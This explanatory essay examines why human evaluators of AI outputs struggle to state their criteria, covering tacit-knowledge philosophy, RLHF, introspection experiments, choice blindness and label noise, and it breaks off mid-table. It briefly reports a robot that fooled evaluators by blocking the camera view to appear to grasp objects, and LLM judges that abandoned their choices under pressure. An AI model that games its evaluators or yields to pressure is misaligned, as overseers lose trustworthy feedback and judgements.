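# Judging AI outputs by criteria people cannot state

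## What does it mean to recognise acceptable behaviour without being able to state the criteria?

Developers of AI systems depend on people to judge whether the systems' outputs are good. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement: models do tasks, human judges say which results they prefer, and developers use those preferences as a training signal. An "evaluator" is anyone who does this judging, whether a paid annotator, a specialist or an ordinary user.

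Evaluators can often tell a good output from a bad one without being able to say what decided it. Philosophers and sociologists have written about this since at least the 1940s. It matters for AI because a model that learns from people's verdicts gets only what those people were able to record. Experts have this problem too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals by their agreement with experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before revising their scores. They estimate human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs of proposals at 77%, against 60% for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The size of that gap is approximate because there were so few pairs.

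### A rejected reply

Suppose a broadband company uses a chatbot to answer its customers and pays a reviewer to check the replies. A customer writes that her internet is still down and asks when someone is coming. The chatbot thanks her for her patience, apologises for the inconvenience, gives the next free appointment (Thursday, between eight and one), adds a link for confirming it, and offers further help. The appointment is real and the link works, but the reviewer rejects the reply. When her supervisor asks what is wrong with it, she rereads it and finds nothing. The reply is polite and correct, but she still wouldn't send it.

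The reviewer's screen also shows the customer's account, with two earlier reports of the same fault and an engineer's visit that never happened. The chatbot received only the latest message.

The judgement, the criteria and the context are distinct. The judgement is the reviewer's rejection of the reply. A criterion is a property that counts for or against a reply and that someone could write down and apply to other replies, such as "offers to make the booking for the customer". The context is the set of facts about the customer, the company and the occasion that bear on whether the reply is acceptable, such as the missed visit or the staff's habit of telephoning customers they have let down. A reviewer's criterion may be good (after a missed visit, mention it before anything else) but useless to a chatbot that has no record of the missed visit, and a chatbot with the whole account history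 may still lack a criterion for using it. The history in this case is hidden context, a term for anything that influences the evaluator but does not reach the model that learns from her.

### Four reasons for the silence

The reviewer's blank answer has at least four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The most ordinary explanation is that nobody asked her the right question. She knows about the missed visit and that staff here call the customer after one. But her supervisor asked what was wrong with the reply, and nothing in the reply is wrong, so it doesn't occur to her to mention something that everyone in the office knows. If she had been given a form with two buttons and no text box, she couldn't have mentioned it at all. The remedy is to ask her about the situation as well as the text, including what she knows about this customer that the chatbot did not.

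Suppose instead that the phrase about patience set her against the reply within a second, and she has no idea that it did. Asking her why she rejected the reply will not help much, and she may well give a reason that had nothing to do with it. Psychologists have studied at length how often people do this. The remedy is an experiment that doesn't require her to know her own reasons. The company can show her versions of the reply that differ in a single phrase and see which change turns a rejection into an approval.

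The reviewer may also have had no criterion to report. Until this morning, she had never considered whether a company may thank a customer for patience the customer has shown no sign of having. She began to mind only when she read the reply. However honest and self-aware she was, a list of criteria she wrote last week would have left this out, and some of the replies she approved then may break the rule she is now forming. Evaluators therefore need to see outputs first, write and revise their criteria as they grade, and then go back over their earlier grades.

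A reviewer may also state a criterion and find that it doesn't capture what she means. Suppose she says a chatbot's reply should "acknowledge what the customer has been through." Her supervisor points out that the reply already apologises for the inconvenience, but she says that isn't the kind of acknowledgement she meant. They add that the apology must be specific. The next version of the chatbot recites the dates of the customer's two fault reports and the missed visit, which satisfies the rule but reads like a charge sheet. Making the rule longer only shifts the difficulty to the new wording. Worked examples help, and so does practice alongside people who already apply the phrase well. Where the stakes are high, the company may have to leave the decision to one of those people.

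### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", which became the subject's slogan. He popularised the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that people show in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. His standard example is recognising faces. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) describes a slide file of 550 facial features from which British police asked witnesses to pick the closest eyes, lips and chin. The resulting composite served only as one clue among others. Photographs were not always enough either, since the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only from a film of the man walking.

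Polanyi explains this by how we direct our attention. We attend to the face and rely on its features, and nobody can rely on something in this way while also examining it for its own sake. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misplays the stroke. On this account, the reviewer has trouble reporting her grounds because she used them as clues to whether the reply would do. Polanyi still thought analysis could help. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and he held that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it so long as we then put it back together. "Cannot tell" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of later work on the subject, points out that the slogan leaves open whether "cannot" means not now or not ever, and whether each element is impossible to put into words or only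 all of them at once.

Gilbert Ryle's work is relevant when the reviewer can state her criteria but they don't settle anything. Ryle argued that people can act intelligently without first consulting a truth about how to act. Consulting a truth is itself something people do well or badly, so if doing it well required consulting a further truth, nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a version of this argument that Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll. A student accepts the premises of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts that too but still does not see it, and more statements of the same kind will not help. "Knowing a rule is knowing how," Ryle concluded. The supervisor who keeps lengthening the rule about apologies has the same problem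 as the teacher, because the additions don't supply the ability to apply the rule.

Philosophers still dispute Ryle's regress argument. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, following Carl Ginet, reply that people can use what they know without first contemplating it, as someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking about it, so the regress need not start. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, answers that much of this debate misreads Ryle. On her reading, he used "knowing that" to mean consulting recipes, maxims and instructions, and "knowing how" to mean the ability to act intelligently without consulting them. The dispute matters little to someone writing criteria, because even Ryle's opponents have to explain why a learner can hear a true statement about how to swim and still drown.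 They often answer that she must also grasp the statement in a practical way, and a written criterion can't supply that grasp.

In the 1970s Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, visited British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none of them managed it from written sources alone. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. A cyclist cannot balance by working through the formula for balancing, though a robot with faster reactions might. Collective knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life. In Collins's example, a machine could take over much of a master baker's work, but not the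 judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but cannot do the same for collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee", which leaves open the possibility that they one day might.

In Collins's scheme, the reviewer who never thought to mention the missed visit has relational knowledge. Knowledge of what these customers and staff consider a decent acknowledgement looks collective. Her unnoticed reaction to a phrase is closest to somatic knowledge, because the obstacle lies in her and an outsider can get round it with the right experiment. The criterion she formed when she read the reply has no obvious place in the scheme, because Collins classifies knowledge that somebody already holds. He adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to anyone trying to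 acquire them. "I just wouldn't send it" is therefore a poor guide to the remedy.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins treats a skill as less tacit once a machine can perform it, even though the person with the skill can say no more about it than before. The objection has some force here, because a model might one day predict all of the reviewer's rejections. Her knowledge would then be more explicit by Collins's standard, but she and her supervisor would still have no criterion to read.

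### How judgements become training

Machine-learning researchers can use such judgements without anyone explaining them. An evaluator sees two outputs and picks one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this old idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it.

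The best-known example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a backflip by a simulated robot called Hopper. Nobody wrote a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour) for the backflip. Instead, a person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers gave this feedback themselves. On the paper's standard tasks, contractors made most of the comparisons, working from a one- or two-sentence description of the goal and taking three to five seconds per pair.

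OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, a few lines of code that rewarded backward rotation and gave extra credit for height, and it produced a backflip. So people could state criteria for a backflip, but on this one task, training the system on people's comparisons was faster and produced a much more elegant one.

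To turn choices into something a machine can optimise, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Give each output a score, *r*. The probability that the evaluator prefers output A to output B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that an evaluator will prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for an output that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. Chess ratings work on a similar principle. The scores come from a neural network called the reward model, and training adjusts this network to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The score for a video clip is the sum of the scores of its moments. A second round of training then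 pushes the robot or chatbot towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Comparing pairs of clips does not require anyone to state a criterion, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but it does not record one either. Each entry in the 2017 database consists of two clips and a value for the choice. When an evaluator could not compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out, so the database has no record of the cases people found hardest. They also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, to allow for human error. This is sensible, but it means that a judgment made for good reasons the model cannot detect looks the same as a mistake.

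Unstated grounds are also hard to check. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead fooled evaluators by putting its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers addressed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see. In another task, contractors were given an explicit criterion, which was to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright. Their feedback then worked better than artificial feedback computed from the task's true reward, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction.

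Polanyi described this kind of teaching decades earlier. He wrote that defining a word by pointing at examples leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by his own effort, and that a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. A preference label is a kind of pointing. The gap is fairly narrow for the backflip, because nearly everything that matters is visible in the video, but it is wide for the broadband company. Suppose the reviewer prefers a second reply that leaves out the thanks, offers to make the booking and is forty words shorter. She might dislike thanks, like offers of help or prefer short replies, and her choice doesn't show which. Neither reply mentions the missed visit, so her choice also can't show whether she wanted it mentioned.

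The main alternative to learning from people's choices is to write the criteria down first. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, and an LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs in a person's place, usually by following written instructions such as a rubric. The broadband company's rubric might award five points for correct information, three for courtesy and two for telling the customer what to do next. The LLM judge scores a reply on each criterion, and in training the total replaces the reward model's score. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* that developers now improve models mainly with rubrics, "constitutions" (lists of general principles) and verifiers (programs that check an answer).

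People can read, dispute and amend a rubric much more easily than a database of choices. But the reply that the reviewer rejected scores ten out of ten on the rubric. The company could add a line about missed visits, but only if the reviewer had thought to mention them and the LLM judge could see the customer's account. Spangher and colleagues compared written criteria with models trained directly on people's judgements in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. The directly trained models predicted the judgements better in every field, though the researchers do not call the difference tacit knowledge.

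## How well do people know why they judge as they do?

A supervisor who wants to know why a reviewer rejected a chatbot's reply will usually ask her, but her answer helps only if she knows why she rejected it. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often people know the reasons for their judgments. This matters for AI training because a reviewer's mistaken account of her reasons can end up in a rubric and affect the grade of every later reply.

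### The stockings experiment

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to the public as a consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, said which was the best quality and explained why. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

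In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean" with "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Word pairs like this raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

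People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving readers found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. An evaluator who made this mistake would give the company a criterion that had nothing to do with her judgements.

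Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's slogan, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know." They argue that people answer "why" questions by working out what would plausibly cause such a response. For example, the weave of a stocking seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table. When the researchers described some of the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders' predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports.

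On this account, people will be right about their reasons whenever the plausible cause is also the real one. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed on five points, including whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how much each point had influenced them. For ratings of her intelligence, the reported influences had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Outsiders who never saw the file estimated the influences about as accurately as the women who had read it.

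If this is right, an evaluator's reasons may be accurate for some criteria and useless for others. People generally agree that a factual error should lower a reply's score, so a reviewer who says an error lowered the score she gave is probably right. They agree far less about what makes an apology sound sincere, so her explanation of that judgment deserves less trust.

### What the critics said

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people turned out to be no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position for fear of looking silly, and that in some of the other experiments, a participant who named a different reason could have been right that it mattered more. They didn't claim to have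 shown that people could never report their reasons accurately, for example with coaching or if someone interrupted them while they were deciding.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers the wrong question when they asked about position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that shoppers look along the row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items. A shopper who compares each pair with the one before, and keeps the newer pair unless it seems worse, will end up choosing one on the right. She can honestly deny that she chose by position, because her reason is the comparison and position only sets the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks think that many claims of unconscious influence rest on weak tests of awareness. They ask researchers to test awareness promptly and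 reliably, with questions that are about the actual decision and sensitive enough to bring out what people know.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's re-examination of the stockings experiment, similarly distinguishes the process of deciding, which is the proper target of introspection, from the causes of that process. On that view, the experiment is no evidence that people are bad at observing their own decisions. This is fair to the shopper, but a company that trains a model on her preferences still needs to know that the order of the display affected them, and she can't tell it that.

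Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), criticize the logic of Nisbett and Wilson's thesis and say that no evidence could refute it. Nisbett and Wilson count a wrong answer as evidence that people can't observe their reasons, but they attribute a right answer to a shared theory that happened to fit, unless the person does better than outsiders. A reviewer with perfect knowledge of her own mind would fail that test whenever her reasons were ordinary enough for an outsider to guess.

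Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, because they considered the original statistical tests unsuitable, and found clear evidence that the women had access to their reasons. The original correlations compared group averages across only five influences. An average can't show whether the woman most influenced by the spilled coffee knew that it had influenced her. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, makes a related complaint about experiments that show each person a single version and conceal what varies between versions. Such experiments are ideal for making people look ignorant of themselves, because a participant who has seen one file has little basis for saying how a different file would have affected their judgement.

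### When reports are reliable

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report information reliably if they attended to it and still have it in short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at a given moment. When asked about something they never attended to, people have nothing to recall, so they infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon attribute the errors that Nisbett and Wilson collected to questions of this kind.

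Their account suggests questioning a reviewer straight after she judges a reply, while it is still fresh, and asking about that reply rather than her general approach. She can answer "What did you notice as you read it?" from memory, but to answer "Why do you reject replies?" she has to select and summarise many memories, and will probably fill the gaps with theory. Thinking aloud while reading is better still in this respect, though asking people for reasons they would not otherwise have considered can change the judgement itself.

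Ericsson and Simon also note that people report less about processes they have repeated so often that they have become automatic. This is a problem for companies that rely on experts, because a reviewer who has read ten thousand replies may have less to say about the next one than a beginner, who still works through it step by step.

Even a sincere and accurate report can leave things out. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment on concept learning in which people wrote down the rule they were using to classify items and then sorted a test set. A week later, they sorted the set again from their written rules, and strangers sorted it from the same rules. The participants' second sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one, so they had evidently known something a week earlier that they hadn't written down. The loss was modest, since all the sortings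 agreed fairly well. The rules also averaged only about eight words, and longer ones might have included some of what was missing. The gap was widest in the middle of learning, when people were considering complicated hypotheses. Rules written at the start of the experiment, or once people had mastered the concept, left out almost nothing.

### Comparing what judges say with what they do

Researchers can use a method called policy capturing to check an evaluator's stated reasons against her decisions. It fits a separate formula to each evaluator rather than relying on group averages.

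The researcher first describes a set of cases by their "cues", the features that might matter. For the broadband company's replies, these could be whether the information is correct, whether the reply offers a next step, how long it is and how polite it is. The reviewer then rates perhaps a hundred replies in which the cues vary as independently of one another as possible. The researcher uses linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data, to find the weights that best reproduce her ratings:

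$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1x_{i1} + b_2x_{i2} + \dots + b_kx_{ik}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted rating of reply $i$, $x_{i1}$ is its value on the first cue, and $b_1$ is how much the rating changes when that cue rises by one unit. Because cues come in different units (words of length, say, or points of politeness), the researcher multiplies each weight by how much its cue typically varies and turns the results into shares of 100. Finally, the reviewer divides 100 points among the same cues according to how much she thinks each one influenced her. An invented result might look like this:

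| Cue | Share fitted from her ratings | Share she states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information | 55 | 35 |
| Offers a next step | 30 | 25 |
| Length | 10 | 20 |
| Politeness | 5 | 20 |

The invented reviewer spreads her points too evenly, and real judges tend to do the same. In a 1971 review of this research, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges overestimate how much they rely on minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. A company that built a rubric from such stated weights would give politeness far more influence than its reviewers do.

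The table makes the comparison look more straightforward than it is. The fitted weights depend on the replies in the sample, so if every reply is correct, correctness gets no weight, however much the reviewer cares about it. When two cues usually occur together, regression cannot reliably separate their effects. A reviewer may also know what matters to her without being able to express it as shares of 100.

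Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested this last possibility in 1989 and 1992 by giving people an easier task than producing weights. Each person looked at a collection of fitted policies, one derived from their own ratings and the others from other people's, and tried to pick out their own. Participants did this much more often than chance would predict, so some of the apparent lack of self-insight was difficulty putting knowledge into numbers.

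Recognition is a lenient test, however, because a participant who knows only that one unusual cue dominated her ratings can find the right policy without knowing any other weights. The researcher also chooses the cues in advance, so participants can't recognise or reject a cue the researcher left out. The reviewer at the broadband company might pick her policy out of twenty and still never mention the missed engineer's visit. A fitted policy may be useful even when she can't recognise it, since the company can use it to predict her ratings.

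### Choices that people did not make

Policy capturing assumes that the evaluator at least knows what she chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested that assumption. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred the face they had just rejected. This is called choice blindness.

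Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to the annotation of AI outputs. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. After some choices, they saw a new page with a single reply, labelled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. On four of each person's 20 trials, this was actually the reply they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps.

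One participant had preferred an explanation that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, but the justification page showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this reply as "specific and accurate" and cited its statement about the object's brightness in the sky.

That example makes the result look worse than it was. Wu sorted the justifications for the undetected swaps into three kinds. In 42 cases, people accepted the substitute and drew their reasons from it, as with Lucifer. These clear cases of inventing reasons for a choice they had not made account for 21% of all swaps and about a quarter of the undetected ones. In 71 cases, people wrote something generic that would fit either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". In the other 69, they gave reasons that matched the reply they had actually chosen, which was no longer on the screen,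 so they seem to have remembered quite well why they chose it. The split is approximate, because language models did the initial sorting, followed by manual checks, and a second round of review moved 13 cases in or out of categories.

Some participants probably noticed swaps but didn't report them at the time. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in the justification that the wrong reply was displayed. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of them described it in a questionnaire afterwards despite not having objected to any swap. A paid worker who notices an apparent website fault has little reason to report it in a box meant for justifying a choice.

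The design also made swaps easy to miss. The substitute appeared without the rejected alternative or a label, whereas professional annotation tools often keep both replies on the screen. The stakes were low and the texts were unfamiliar. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been nearly tied. Wu cites earlier work in which people caught between a third and a half of the swaps involving their own moral attitudes, which suggests that people keep better track of choices they care about.

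Forgetting what one chose is different from not knowing why one chose it. A reviewer might reject a reply for a good reason, lose track of which reply it was after reading twenty more, and then defend the wrong one out of politeness or confusion, even though her original judgement was sound. In the experiment, the first click recorded the participant's real preference and the deception came afterwards, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. The experiment does show that a justification written after the choice is weak evidence of what produced the choice, which is a problem for anyone who plans to turn such justifications into criteria.

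### Do language models know what they chose?

A company that uses LLM judges may not entirely avoid the problem. Wu tested fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose a reply and explained its choice, and the experimenter then calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

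The earlier answer was still in the conversation, so a model could catch the error by rereading it. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a choice and no explanation. Acceptance of the error rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most of all in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught the error almost every time. Wu takes the increases as a sign that some models had been matching text instead of monitoring their own judgements. But the choice remained in the conversation in every case, so the results are better evidence of how models use a transcript than of whether they know their reasons.

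Pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the thirteen models that received the instruction in its intended form gave way a median of 91% of the time. The models could remember their choices but didn't stick to them. For an LLM judge this may be the more serious fault, because a company can easily record the judge's choices but can't easily tell which ones the judge would change if challenged.

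### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu's last experiment tested how much damage wrong labels do. Wu took about 160,000 labelled pairs of replies, reversed a share of the labels at random and trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wu then measured how far, on average, the models scored the preferred reply above the other on new pairs. This margin halved for the smaller model when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger model at about 33%.

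Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it ranks the preferred reply first. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in the smaller model, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. A company tracking only accuracy would have little warning.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains much of the difference between the two measures. Rearranged, it gives A's lead over B when evaluators prefer A with probability $p$:

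$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 90% for a pair, A leads by about 2.2 points. If a fault reverses 16% of the labels at random, only 77% of the recorded labels will favor A, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 points. So even a perfect learner would give A roughly half the lead it should have. It would still rank A first, but with less confidence.

Wu also found that the corrupted reward models made worse choices. When they picked the best of up to 64 replies to the same prompt, a reward model trained on the original labels rated their selections lower as the corruption increased. At 50% corruption, the selections were no better than random, which is inevitable because labels reversed half the time carry no information. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, which would have looked like progress to anyone relying on them.

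The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, while reversing the same number at random changed about 20%. Wu points out that LLM judges were also most willing to accept a choice they hadn't made when the call was close. The experiment is harsher than real evaluation, though, because it reversed every label on the close pairs, and an evaluator who guessed would get about half of them right.

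### Annotations that may express no preference

The evaluators discussed so far had some basis for their choices, even if they misreported it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether some annotations express any preference at all. They borrow the idea of a "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. Respondents wanted to cooperate, so they made up an opinion on the spot.

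Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which records people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator scored the same greeting ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, which records how harmful people think requests are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that the researchers consider equivalent. When the same person rated a pair of similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

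The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the message, the reply and the model were identical but the scores differed by 15 points or more. They classed 25 as non-attitudes because they saw nothing in the content that could support such different scores. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form from whatever strikes them at the time. For example, a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

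These proportions describe only the cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, and the classification depends on their view of what could reasonably matter. Hidden context could account for some of the supposed non-attitudes. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for its helpful advice, the chatbot says "You're welcome", and the annotator gives 100 on one occasion and 50 on another. The matching covers that exchange but not the earlier advice, which may have been good the first time and poor the second. The reworded requests are also not always equivalent. A question about reverse-engineering an app may seem more or less harmful depending on who appears to be asking, and an annotator who rates the two versions differently for that reason is using a criterion.

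Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. They also accept that variable answers can be informative. Someone who prefers option A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and a model can reasonably learn that.

The inconsistency affected the overall verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect for what looks like routine data cleaning, and it shifts verdicts towards harmful.

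This does not show that the filtered verdicts are more correct. An annotator who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may be arithmetical. Removing people from a small panel will also overturn some close votes, regardless of who is removed. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models, so a company that adopted it without checking might only make its panel stricter.

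### Telling a tacit criterion from none

An evaluator who can't explain her verdict may have a criterion she cannot state, or she may have none. Asking her again won't settle which, because people can give fluent reasons without having a criterion. Her later judgements are better evidence. If she rejected a reply because of a stable criterion, she should reject the same reply next month, as well as other versions of it that keep whatever she objects to.

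Ghafouri and colleagues turn this into a measurement. An evaluator's consistency over time is the share of repeated items that she scores alike on both occasions:

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_{i,1} - r_{i,2}| \le \tau\,\big]$$

The two scores for item $i$ are $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$. The bracket equals 1 if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$ (for example, 15 points on a 100-point scale) and 0 otherwise. For a choice between two outputs, the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match. The same sum works for items that the researcher has reworded or shown in a different order.

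The broadband company could slip 20 repeated pairs into its reviewer's queue. If she were choosing at random, she would match her earlier answers about ten times on average, and she would match 15 or more only about 2% of the time. A score of 17 would therefore be good evidence that she is judging by something consistent, even if all she can say is that she "just wouldn't send it". The company would have to leave enough time for her to forget her first answers, since she might otherwise repeat them from memory. It would also have to show her the same customer history both times, since new facts might give her good reason to change her answer.

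Whether rewording should change a judgement depends on what is being judged. When an evaluator rates how dangerous a request is, a change of phrase that keeps the meaning shouldn't matter, and an evaluator who swings from 100 to 0 is reacting to the wording. But phrasing is much of what a reviewer judges in a reply to an upset customer. If she approves every version without the line about patience and rejects every version with it, she is being consistent, and the company has found her criterion. Whoever runs the test has to decide beforehand which differences should be irrelevant, and that decision is itself a judgement about what makes a reply good.

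Consistency also doesn't show that a criterion is good, or that it is the one the company asked for. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when others read it as "emotionally supportive". She would pass every repetition test. A shopper who always chose the stockings on the right would also pass, unless someone rearranged the stockings between tests.

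## How much depends on context that nobody wrote down?

The broadband company's reviewer can at least see the customer's history when she judges a reply. Evaluators who compare chatbot replies often get only a question and two replies, and have to work out who is asking and why.

### The user an evaluator imagines

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" Suppose one reply describes antioxidants and mental alertness, and another is mostly about blood pressure. An evaluator can't choose between them without assuming something about the asker. The first reply is a good answer for a healthy office worker, but it leaves out what someone with high blood pressure most needs to know. The evaluator will probably also assume a purpose, such as idle curiosity, and a setting, such as a quick chat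 on a phone. She may not notice these assumptions, and the preference label has no place to record them.

Suppose a second evaluator thinks of her father, who takes tablets for his blood pressure, and chooses the other reply. Both evaluators may share the criterion that a reply should tell people what matters most for their health. Their labels still conflict, and anyone reading them would think the evaluators disagreed about quality. The labels don't record that the evaluators had different people in mind, so a reward model trained on them can't take that into account.

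In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. One circumstance that would reverse a judgement shows that it is non-basic, but we can't prove that a judgement is basic however many circumstances we check. The judgement that the antioxidant reply is better no longer holds once the asker mentions hypertension. The judgement that a reply should not invent a medical study holds in far more circumstances, but even that fails if the asker is writing a spoof.

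In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) apply Sen's distinction to AI training. They think that many, perhaps most, requests for a preference call for a non-basic judgement, and that a model trained on the answers may learn the assumptions behind them.

People can also be wrong about which of their own judgements are basic. Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions*, a magazine account of Sen's work, takes an example from a 1967 paper of his. A white American who considers privileging white people a basic value of civilisation might change his mind if he had to live as a black man for a long time. An evaluator's assurance that her verdict would hold for any user is therefore weak evidence, and it is better to change the user and see whether her verdict changes.

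### Judging with and without context

Malaviya and colleagues tried this with invented users. They sampled 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each query by how much it left unspecified, allowing more than one label per query.

| Kind of query | Example | Share of queries |
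|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
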